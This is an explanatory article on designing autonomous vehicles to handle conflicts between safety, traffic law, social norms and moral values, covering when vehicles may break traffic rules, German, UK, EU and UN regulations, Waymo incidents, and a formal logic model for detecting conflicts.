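# How autonomous vehicles can be designed to handle conflicts between safety, traffic law, social norms and moral values

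## What is a value conflict in traffic, and why does it need to be designed for?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer system drives for part or all of a journey. Like a human driver, it should avoid harm, obey traffic law, show consideration for other people on the road and reach its destination on time. Usually it can do all of these at once. When they conflict, either the engineers have decided beforehand which should take priority or they have left it to whatever the software happens to compute. Conflict-sensitive design is a research approach to making these decisions beforehand. Developers look for possible conflicts, rank the values involved and test the vehicle's behaviour before it reaches the road.

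Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and four other computer scientists, who coined the name, illustrate it with an example in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025). An autonomous car is driving on a quiet suburban road when a dog runs out in front of it. The car brakes hard, and within a fraction of a second it must also take one of three paths. It can swerve towards the oncoming traffic, where another autonomous car may or may not make room. It can steer right and hit the roadside barrier. Or it can carry straight on and hit the dog.

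Swerving left endangers the people in both cars, puts the vehicle on a side of the road where the law normally forbids it to drive, and forces the oncoming driver to react. Steering into the barrier damages property and may put the passengers at some risk in order to spare an animal. Carrying straight on protects the people and keeps the car in its lane, but injures the animal. Rakow and her co-authors count the first two options as risking only material damage. This understates the risk of swerving, since their own illustration allows for a crash with the oncoming car, which can hurt people even at suburban speeds.

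How much the dog should count is unsettled. In May 2026, experts drafting United Nations rules for automated driving considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

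*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) defines a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value. The conflict may be between people who disagree about what matters, or between values that a single vehicle should uphold at the same time. The dog case involves both to some degree.

### The vehicles and the values

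The vehicles in question are autonomous traffic agents: automated systems, such as self-driving cars or delivery robots, that choose their own actions in public traffic. Rakow and Schwammberger (2023), in *Brake or Drive*, restrict the term to levels three to five of a six-step scale. The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sorts automation by who does which part of the driving. (The same standard lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms and prefers "automated driving system". Researchers have mostly gone on using the older words.)

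| Level | Name | Who drives | Who takes over at a failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human driver | The human driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The human driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The human driver |
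| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person who must respond when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a typical driver could manage | The system |

From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, so it has to handle value conflicts on the road first. At level 3 a person must still be ready to take over. At level 4 the person in the car is a passenger who may be asleep, and the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue. Neither a human takeover nor a safe stop helps much with the dog, because no person could take over in a fraction of a second and the car has no room to stop.

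Except at the two ends of the scale, each system also has an operational design domain (ODD): the road, weather, speed and other conditions it is designed for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An ODD describes what the technology can handle. The suburban road may be well within those limits, with every sensor and brake working as intended, but the ODD provides no basis for choosing between the barrier and the dog. Rakow and colleagues therefore propose extending the ODD with a ranking of goals and with conditions for handing over a decision, to create a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD).

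The values fall into four kinds. Safety values concern physical harm, as when a car keeps enough distance to stop if the one in front brakes. Legal values concern duties under traffic law, such as waiting at a red light even when the junction is empty. Social values concern what people on the road expect of one another, for example that one of two approaching cars will wait where a street narrows to let the other through. Moral values concern the interests of others, whether or not anyone enforces them, as when a driver spares an animal. Rakow and Schwammberger give a more ordinary example, the choice between saving fuel and saving travel time.

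These kinds overlap, and a driver can satisfy one while neglecting a related one. Rakow and colleagues describe a vehicle that overtakes a cyclist lawfully and without contact, but closely enough to intimidate. Spray from a wet road or the noise of the pass may also trouble the cyclist, and a system that records only distance and speed would miss both.

### Near-collisions and value conflicts

Traffic engineers already used the word "conflict" in a narrower sense. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, trace its first practical use to a team at General Motors in the late 1960s. The team wanted to measure danger without waiting for crashes, which are rare, partly random and often unreported. Near-collisions happen far more often, and an observer can watch how they develop. Participants at a 1977 workshop in Oslo proposed what became the common definition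 of a conflict, a situation in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if their movements don't change. In the Swedish method, a trained observer notes who brakes or swerves first, then estimates that road user's speed and the time left before impact, which together determine the conflict's severity.

A traffic conflict in this sense depends on positions and speeds, while a value conflict depends on what the people and systems involved are trying to achieve. Either can occur without the other. A driver who looks up late and brakes just in time has been in a serious traffic conflict, but braking served every value at stake. A value conflict can also occur when two vehicles are on safe, separate paths, if they cannot give everyone what they want.

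In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) therefore widened the notion of conflict to cover every situation in which road users need one another's cooperation to reach their goals, of which avoiding a collision is only one. Their examples are a car trying to join a highway in dense traffic and a car that wants to go faster than the one ahead. They observe that such conflicts are pervasive on the road.

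### Why obeying the rules does not settle how to drive

A vehicle that obeyed every traffic rule would still have most of its driving left to decide. A speed limit of 50 km/h rules out driving at 60 but leaves open whether to drive at 48 or 35. Many rules in the UK Highway Code are should-rules, which recommend an action, rather than must-rules, which impose a legal duty. Rakow and Schwammberger point out that human drivers use this freedom as they like, and that they interpret ambiguous rules using common sense and knowledge of local road culture. If designers supply only the rules, the vehicle will lack the preferences, common sense and local knowledge that human drivers rely on.

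A second argument concerns events that no rulebook covers in useful detail. Heavy rain may flood a road within moments, or a lorry's load may start to slide off in front of a following car. Even a perfectly consistent, machine-readable version of the law would not specify what the vehicle should do, and there may be too little time to hand control to a human driver.

The most common gap is much less dramatic. Rakow and colleagues describe one truck overtaking another on a motorway. The slower truck has a delivery to make on time, and no regulation requires its driver to slow down, but the driver may do so to keep the traffic behind moving. Suppose, to use invented but realistic figures, that the trucks travel at 80 and 82 km/h and the faster one must gain 100 metres to pass. This takes three minutes, during which it occupies the overtaking lane for about four kilometres. If the slower truck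 drops to 75 km/h, passing takes some 51 seconds, and the slower truck's driver loses roughly three seconds of travel time, leaving aside the effort of speeding up again. An automated truck programmed to obey the law and arrive promptly would keep its speed every time, which is legal but delays the traffic behind.

Too much caution creates a similar problem. On AIhub, Rakow and her co-authors remark that a vehicle which stops whenever it is uncertain can become a hazard to everyone else. Regulators have begun to put such expectations in writing. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must also show that it complies with traffic rules. These two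 requirements can diverge, since a competent driver does more than comply. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the part of the package that is a binding UN regulation counts as adopted unless governments object within six months, a period that runs into early 2027.

The same draft regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which turns a social expectation into a legal one. Someone still has to judge what counts as reasonable, and the rule needed interpreting almost at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal of April 2026 that revised the guidance to clarify that a vehicle may still join a motorway from a ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, although each of these makes other drivers adjust their speed.

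### From rare dilemmas to routine trade-offs

Much early work on the ethics of autonomous vehicles concentrated on a different kind of case, modeled on the trolley problem. In that problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one (Haiden, 2024, *The ethics of autonomous driving*). In the driving version, a crash is unavoidable and the question is whom the car should hit. The Moral Machine, an online survey, put such choices to the public.

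The analogy has weaknesses as a guide to engineering. It assumes a car that cannot avoid the crash but can still control whom it hits, and that knows the outcome of each path with certainty. It also treats the choice as a private moral puzzle, though a society may need to settle it politically. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich called extreme situations a distraction and argued that the hard questions arise in mundane ones, such as how a car should behave at a crosswalk. Much of this argument's strength comes from scale, because a setting in a fleet's software applies at every crosswalk the fleet passes, while one driver's habit affects only the people that driver meets.

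Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, treat the trolley problem as a continuous one. They argue that a vehicle in ordinary traffic is always distributing risk among road users, whether or not its designers intended it. A car passing between a cyclist and oncoming traffic lowers the risk to one by moving away from it, but raises the risk to the other. Braking does not resolve this trade-off. Rakow and colleagues similarly hold that classical dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic while trade-offs among values are common. They offer this plausible claim as an observation, not a measurement.

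Conflict-sensitive design grew out of three earlier works that approached these trade-offs differently. In 2019, Damm and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg, including Rakow, published a formal model of conflict between two vehicles with their own goals and possibly mistaken beliefs. They mentioned morality only in passing, as one of the things that the weights on the goals should reflect. In 2023, Rakow and Schwammberger started from traffic law and proposed searching for rules that contradict one another and using moral values to decide which should prevail. In a 2024 talk, *Why we Need a Notion of Conflict for Autonomous Traffic Agents*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues argued that vehicles must notice when a choice affects moral values or personal preferences, not only safety. The 2025 paper combined these approaches by translating values into goals, so that the existing model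 of conflict could be applied to them. A refereed short version by Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity*, followed in July 2026.

The central claim of this work is that developers should anticipate value conflicts and plan the vehicle's response during development, instead of leaving the vehicle to solve moral dilemmas as they arise. Time is one reason, but a better one is that engineers can still change the situation itself during development, whereas only the three bad paths are left at the moment of decision. Rakow and colleagues mention improving what the vehicle perceives, adding or restricting manoeuvres (for instance, by lowering the maximum speed), and relaxing goals such as punctuality.

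Suppose the car in the dog example needs half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than 9 from 30 km/h. If the dog appears 15 metres ahead, the faster car must swerve or hit it at nearly 30 km/h, while the slower car can stop well before reaching it, so no dilemma arises. Driving slower makes the journey longer and perhaps makes drivers behind impatient, so a value conflict remains. But it is now a routine conflict between travel time and a margin of safety, which people can discuss months in advance using figures like these.

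Rakow and colleagues accept that designers will not foresee every conflict. The vehicle must therefore still be able to recognise a conflict on the road, resolve it where its designers have allowed it to, and otherwise pass the decision on.

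## When may an autonomous vehicle break a traffic rule?

Whether to break a traffic rule is the most disputed choice designers could leave to a vehicle. If an ambulance came up behind them in a narrow street, many human drivers would put two wheels on the pavement to let it through. Driving on the pavement is normally an offence in the United Kingdom, and the Highway Code advises against mounting the kerb even for an emergency vehicle, but the police would probably not prosecute.

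Unlike the human driver, an automated car in the same street chooses in a way its makers decided beforehand. It also records its position, speed and braking, so every breach leaves evidence. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, ask whether the authorities should then prosecute every recorded breach, including the small ones they overlook in human drivers.

Some writers want automated vehicles to follow traffic rules strictly. Others would let them break a rule when following it would be more dangerous. Still others hold that the law, read as a whole, already contains the exceptions a vehicle needs.

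### Strict compliance

One argument for strict compliance is that engineers have no democratic mandate to change traffic rules. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) examines a proposal to make automated cars drive more like people. If most drivers ignore the speed limit on some stretch of road, a car that imitates them will ignore it too. But traffic rules have at least indirect democratic approval, and engineers who program a fleet to exceed the limit in effect legalise speeding there without it.

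Accountability is another concern. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a crash may have to justify the decision to a judge. Mecacci and colleagues doubt that a similar procedure would work for a machine, or that vehicles of the near future will be able to tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. They accept that some breaches are desirable, and give crossing the solid line as an example, but they object to leaving that judgement to the car.

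Predictability matters because other people on the road act on what they expect. Someone who steps off the kerb when cars have a red light relies on the approaching car to stop. Reed and colleagues note that if people come to expect automated cars always to stop at red, failing to stop might legally count as driving without reasonable consideration for others. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) add that predictability helps policymakers, because a compliant fleet will slow down when a legislature lowers a speed limit, while human drivers may not.

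In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. It received 178 replies from carmakers, police forces, charities, individuals and others, and Reed and colleagues analysed the published ones. Some respondents feared that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit. Some argued that the existing tolerance makes up for inaccurate old speedometers and drivers' brief lapses of attention, neither of which should affect an automated car. Others said that if a manoeuvre needs excess speed to end safely, the car should not have started it or should abandon it. The interview study *All things equal* found a similar attitude among ten experts on autonomous vehicles, who considered obedience to the rules paramount.

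One argument against strict compliance is that it can itself be dangerous. *Confident but incomplete*, a 2026 study of how drivers behave at junctions, points out that it can surprise human drivers, hold up traffic and in some cases contribute to accidents. A 2021 study by Noah Goodall, which Reed and colleagues cite, found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when they stopped at junctions probably contributed. The vehicles have changed since then, but the finding illustrates that a lawful stop can still surprise the driver behind.

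Traffic rules can also fail to determine who goes first. *Confident but incomplete* describes a T-junction without signs, in a country where drivers give way to traffic from the right. A car from the west wants to go straight on and must give way to one from the south. The southern car wants to turn left and must give way to one from the east. The eastern car also wants to turn left, across the path of the western car, and must give way to it. If all three cars obey the rules, they will wait until one waives its priority, and the rules do not determine which one should.

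A ban on breaking traffic rules would narrow manufacturers' discretion, but they would still have to interpret vague rules. American traffic codes, for example, require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which an engineer must turn into a number of metres. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* attributes differences in how companies' vehicles behave to the companies' different interpretations of such wording.

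### Justified deviation

Reed and colleagues argue that a vehicle should be able to break a traffic rule when obeying it is riskier than breaking it. They were responding to a 2020 expert report for the European Commission, which recommended that policymakers consider when automated vehicles might depart from traffic rules. Their two test cases, speeding and mounting the pavement, come from the Law Commission's consultation.

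Even the respondents who favoured allowing cars to speed did not want them to go much faster than the limit. They had in mind a car that must finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives, or one that slows gradually after entering a lower limit to avoid braking sharply. Some also wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not attempt dangerous overtakes. One suggestion was to let cars exceed the limit for no more than five or ten seconds. At 10 km/h over the limit, a car gains about 28 metres in ten seconds, which could help it complete an overtake but would hardly shorten its journey.

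Respondents were most willing to let an autonomous vehicle mount the pavement when the purpose was to prevent injury. A majority accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people with impaired sight or hearing might not get out of the way. Others worried about burst tyres and loss of control at speed. The respondents chose to take part, so their views may differ from the public's.

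Reed and colleagues think that trying to write these exceptions into law would fail, because road situations vary too much for anyone to list them in advance. The respondents who would allow a car onto the pavement assumed, among other things, that its sensors could recognise the kerb, the surface and any pedestrians, and that a person would steer it back onto the road. Either assumption may be wrong. Reed and colleagues also do not expect a car to learn the exceptions from examples. Emergencies are rare in training data, and a system that has learned a pattern of behaviour has not learned the reasons for it, so it cannot apply those reasons to a new case or explain them to a court.

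Their alternative is an "ethical goal function", a formula written by people and enacted by legislators that scores possible courses of action by what society values, with road safety first. To decide whether to exceed a speed limit, the car would estimate the collision risk at different speeds, given the road, the weather and the other road users, and choose the speed with the best score. It could assess a move onto the pavement in the same way. Countries could adopt different functions, and a car would switch between them at the border. Manufacturers could adjust things such as comfort within the function's limits, but owners could not alter the function. Reed and colleagues reject a rival proposal, the "ethical knob", which would let passengers choose how far the car favours their own safety, because a selfish setting might kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

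However, Reed and colleagues do not supply such a function. People who disagree about the pavement would also disagree about the numbers, such as how much extra risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save an ambulance ten seconds. Reed and colleagues would settle this through public deliberation, simulation and regular revision. That is a sensible approach, but until a legislature has decided, permission to break rules would leave the weighing to manufacturers, which Reed and colleagues want to avoid. Some companies would welcome the freedom. The supplier Aptiv, in *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"*, promotes a system for finding the safest action even when that action violates the rules of the road.

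Perception errors weaken the argument further. Suppose, with invented figures, that in every 100,000 kilometres a car meets one emergency in which it should mount the pavement, which it always recognises, and five times mistakes something harmless for such an emergency. It will then mount the pavement six times, five of them by mistake. An exception that is right in principle can therefore make streets more dangerous if the car often misjudges when it applies.

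### Exceptions already in the law

De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) note in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that a person who passes a driving test is presumed to have common sense in situations the test did not cover. They argue that an automated vehicle should probably not be given this presumption, and that tests of its knowledge of the road rules should include tests of common sense. They also observe that the law ranks some of the rules that conflict. In their example, which Rakow and Schwammberger take up, a driver must follow a police officer's instruction even if it means breaking a traffic rule. Driving through a red light is therefore lawful when an officer waves the driver on. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic likewise gives directions from officials precedence over signs, signals and road markings.

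D'Amato and colleagues develop this idea for the United States, arguing that critics who see a clash between law and safety consider only the traffic code, which is one part of the law. Courts also recognise a defence of necessity, under which a defendant admits the offence but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's jury instructions require that the defendant reasonably believed in a danger they had not intentionally caused, and that the danger threatened a person with significant and imminent harm. Breaking the law must also have been the only reasonable way to avoid the danger, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

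Courts have described more specific exceptions. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court held that a driver may leave the lane to some degree, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

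D'Amato and colleagues derive design principles from this material. A vehicle owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one to help another. It may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it and obeying the rule would cause more harm than breaking it. Otherwise it must obey explicit rules, including those that human drivers routinely break. Developers who think a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator. Where the wording of a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable. For example, if the code allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the vehicle may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction.

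In one proposed design, the software uses invisible boundaries around the car. The duty-of-care boundary marks the smallest acceptable distance to another road user, given the car's speed and the road's grip. When another road user crosses it, the car should respond but is not yet allowed to break a traffic rule, because a collision may not be imminent. The collision boundary lies at or just outside the car's body, with a small allowance for sensor error.

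These principles give a fairly clear answer to the dog example. The autonomous vehicle may not swerve into the path of the oncoming car, because it owes that car's occupants a duty of care. Even on an empty road, Florida's wording would not excuse crossing the line to save the dog, since it refers only to harm to persons.

The ambulance case is harder because no collision is imminent, so the principle for emergencies does not permit the car to mount the pavement. British law may permit it. The Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses someone who drives off the road to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. The Law Commission found very little case law on how far this exception extends, so it is unclear whether it covers a driver who only makes way for the people saving the life.

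This uncertainty is a general weakness of the necessity defence, because engineers need to know beforehand whether it will cover a breach and courts decide only after the event. Few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and in the United States a state court's ruling binds only that state. The defendants in the cases that D'Amato and colleagues cite were also human drivers, and a jury might treat a company that programs a breach months in advance differently from a person who reacts to sudden danger. D'Amato and colleagues nevertheless conclude that automated vehicles need no new laws. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues instead that it would be reckless to deploy such vehicles before legislators have adapted the law to them.

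When a crash is imminent, these writers agree more than their labels suggest. Even Mecacci and colleagues accept that crossing a solid line can be right. They disagree mainly about situations without an imminent crash and about who should decide them. For most of these situations, the restraint of D'Amato and colleagues seems the best policy, because a car that keeps to the speed limit while people debate the rule loses only a little time. The ambulance case is different, because a patient's life may depend on how quickly the ambulance gets through. A legislature could permit automated cars to move onto a clear pavement at walking pace for an emergency vehicle, which would be much easier to agree on than a complete goal function.

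### What official texts require

Germany has gone furthest in writing such priorities down. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport minister issued 20 rules for automated driving. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote the opening ones in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. These make safety for all road users the primary purpose and allow licensing only if the technology promises to reduce harm. Later rules require a system to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, so the suburban car would have to hit the dog if that were necessary to spare the people. They also forbid the system to choose between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features.

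The commission's rules were advice, but parliament turned several of them into law in 2021. No harmonised international rules existed, so the government's bill in the Bundestag proposed national ones for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The resulting amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires these vehicles to be able to comply with traffic rules by themselves. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority and not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The procedural details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026.

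The 2021 amendment also requires a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law to put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve or refuse it. This meets the demand for an accountable person, but it takes time, so it suits a lane blocked by a broken-down lorry much better than an imminent crash.

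The British wording is looser. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", and it travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This test allows for vehicles sometimes breaking the law, but it does not distinguish a breach by mistake from one that the maker planned. The Act also requires ministers to issue safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the Act depends on later regulations.

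The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires them to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they drive. The UN rules described earlier also require compliance. Like German law, the EU regulation forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics when a vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car violates the state's vehicle code or a local traffic law. According to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), the manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the behaviour a potential danger and requests a priority review. Companies must also staff an emergency line on which first responders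 can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. In an emergency, local officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, service area, speeds and operating conditions.

### Parking tickets and school buses

Road incidents bear on this debate only if their cause is known. A car may recognise that a rule applies but wrongly rank something else above it. Or it may rank the rule correctly but fail to detect, or misinterpret, the situation in which it applies. A bystander could not tell these two failures apart. No investigator or news report cited here describes any of the following incidents as a value conflict, and nobody has published a cause for most of them.

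The most common violations are minor. Maxwell reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and 4,178 in 2025. It received another 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July, raising the weekly average from about 80 in 2025 to nearly 145. About a quarter of the tickets since January 2025 were for stopping in spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and others were for double parking or blocking bike lanes. One stretch near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. The fines came to $957,008, or roughly $115 a ticket. Waymo pays them through a city programme for fleets and told reporters that it was working to improve.

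A wrong priority is more plausible here than in the other cases. Many tickets at a single address seem more likely to mean that the cars prioritised stopping close to the passenger than that they made a series of oversights. But the cars may also have misread signs or used a map with the wrong kerb markings.

The school-bus case is much more serious. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025 after reports that Waymo's cars were disobeying this rule. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and public schools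 in Atlanta, Georgia, recorded six. In one Austin incident, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

In December 2025 Waymo announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. The remedy was a software update to make the cars slow down properly and remain stationary. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo had already finished installing the update by 17 November, and the recall filing reported no collisions.

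The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It announced the query three days later and said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo considered every affected car repaired. NHTSA also has to find out what caused these later incidents. Claims Journal does not date the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta, so it is unclear how many occurred after the update.

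NHTSA described the original defect as cars passing a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping", so the cars probably detected the bus. They may have misinterpreted what they detected, either by registering a stationary vehicle but not the meaning of its lights and stop arm, or by misjudging when the signal was over. The software may instead have identified the duty to wait but wrongly given more weight to moving on. The cause is unknown until NHTSA reports. None of the three positions justifies the cars' conduct, because the rule is explicit and driving on averted no harm.

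NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The announcement of the school-bus query did not give a cause for that collision either.

### Freeway closures and the traffic break

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The state imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent this from happening again. In the second week of November, three more Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

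That same week, a Waymo car in San Francisco encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car drives slowly in front of traffic, often weaving across the lanes with its lights on, to slow or stop everyone behind it. The California Highway Patrol, which polices the state's freeways, was running this one. A widely shared video shows the robotaxi speeding past other traffic and coming close to a patrol car. It then appears to try to pass the patrol cars, and at one point switches on its turn signal. The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell reported the incident.

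Effective 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. A spokesperson told reporters that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The main reason was that its vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, though the traffic break contributed. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problems. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere, so the halt affected all five areas where it had offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter's *Waymo Is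 Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts this as the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

The DMV's public statements describe what the cars did in the construction zones but do not explain why. The cars most likely failed to recognise the closure or to identify which lanes it covered, since driving among workers and machinery serves no goal that a designer would rank above the rule. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault in the software or the map, but the cause has not been established.

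The traffic break comes closest to the example that De Freitas and colleagues used. The officers in the patrol cars were giving an instruction that legally overrode the ordinary freedom to change lanes and overtake. The turn signal suggests that the software treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to pass, which would be a failure to interpret the scene, though again nobody has published a finding. If so, a better ranking of the rules would not have helped, because a car can give officers' instructions the highest priority and still disobey one that it does not recognise, such as a patrol car weaving across the lanes.

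## How can a conflict be defined so that a machine can detect it?

A vehicle must recognise a conflict before it can resolve it or pass it on, so engineers need a definition that a computer can check. Conflict-sensitive design takes its definition from the 2019 model by Damm and colleagues.

### Goals, actions and beliefs

The definition starts from the conflict triangle, a model from peace research that the sociologist Johan Galtung explains in *Theories of conflict*. As Damm and colleagues present the model, a conflict involves incompatible goals, opposing actions and inconsistent beliefs. Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Their goals are incompatible if each car's goal is to go through first. Their actions are opposed if both keep moving, and their beliefs are inconsistent if each car's software predicts that the other will wait.

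Galtung labels the corners of the triangle attitude, behaviour and contradiction. The contradiction is the clash of goals, which he separates from the hatred and violence that often follow it. Attitude includes feelings, evaluations and beliefs, but Damm and colleagues keep only the beliefs. That suits a computer, which does not act out of resentment. If a human driver refused to give way out of annoyance, the model would have to represent the annoyance as a goal.

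When both cars know everything relevant, Damm and colleagues define a conflict between car A and car B by three conditions:

1. A would reach all its goals if B did what A asked.
2. B would reach all its goals if A did what B asked.
3. The two cars cannot reach all their goals together.

Suppose each car on the narrow road has to avoid a collision and get through without stopping. Either can do this if the other waits, but they cannot both do it, so they are in conflict. The first two conditions exclude problems that the other car could not solve. If a fallen tree blocks the road, A cannot get through even with B's help, so it is not in conflict with B. Galtung similarly distinguishes frustration, in which someone lacks the means to reach a goal, from conflict, in which goals block one another.

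Whether a situation counts as a conflict depends on how engineers word the goals. If each car only has to get through eventually, one can wait while the other passes, and both succeed. The third condition then fails, so there is no conflict by this definition, even though the cars still have to settle which one waits.

### Possible worlds and winning strategies

A vehicle never has complete information. Its sensors have limited range and may disagree, and it can only estimate what others plan to do. Damm and colleagues therefore define conflict in terms of one car's beliefs, meaning whatever its software treats as true. A possible world is an account of the past, the present and the possible futures that fits a consistent part of the car's evidence. When the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the car has to consider several possible worlds.

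The main symbols of the model are these, with a letter after a symbol to show which car it belongs to:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The basic statements that can be true or false, such as "B is fast" |
| S | The states that a world can be in |
| T | The possible steps from one state to the next |
| λ | A label on each step, giving the actions of A, B and the environment that produce it |
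| π | A list, for each state, of the statements in V that are true there |
| s₀ and sₙ | The starting state and the current state |
| M = (S, T, λ, π, s₀, sₙ) | One possible world |
| ℳ | All the worlds that A considers possible |
| δA | A strategy for A, which fixes A's next action for every history A may believe has happened |
| ΦA | The set of A's goals |
| wA | A's weights: a whole number for each combination of its goals |

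Engineers write the goals in temporal logic, a formal language in which G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". A number sets a time limit, so F≤5(A changes lane) means that A changes lane within five steps. In *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, an extended preprint of the same work, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) write the goal of avoiding collisions as G≤10(pA ≠ pB and pA ≠ pO), which means that for the next ten steps A's position must differ from B's and the obstacle's.

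Even a formula this short can misstate a goal. In the preprint, p records the distance along the road and a separate variable records the lane, so the formula, read literally, counts two cars side by side in different lanes as a collision. Damm and colleagues clearly mean the same position in the same lane, but a computer would check the formula as written.

A strategy is winning for a goal if every course of events that can result from it satisfies the goal. A has a believed winning strategy if a single strategy is winning in every world in ℳ. That strategy may still fail on the road, because A's beliefs may be wrong. If A cannot reach all its goals in every world in ℳ, the weights determine the best combination it can reach, which Damm and colleagues call a maximal subgoal.

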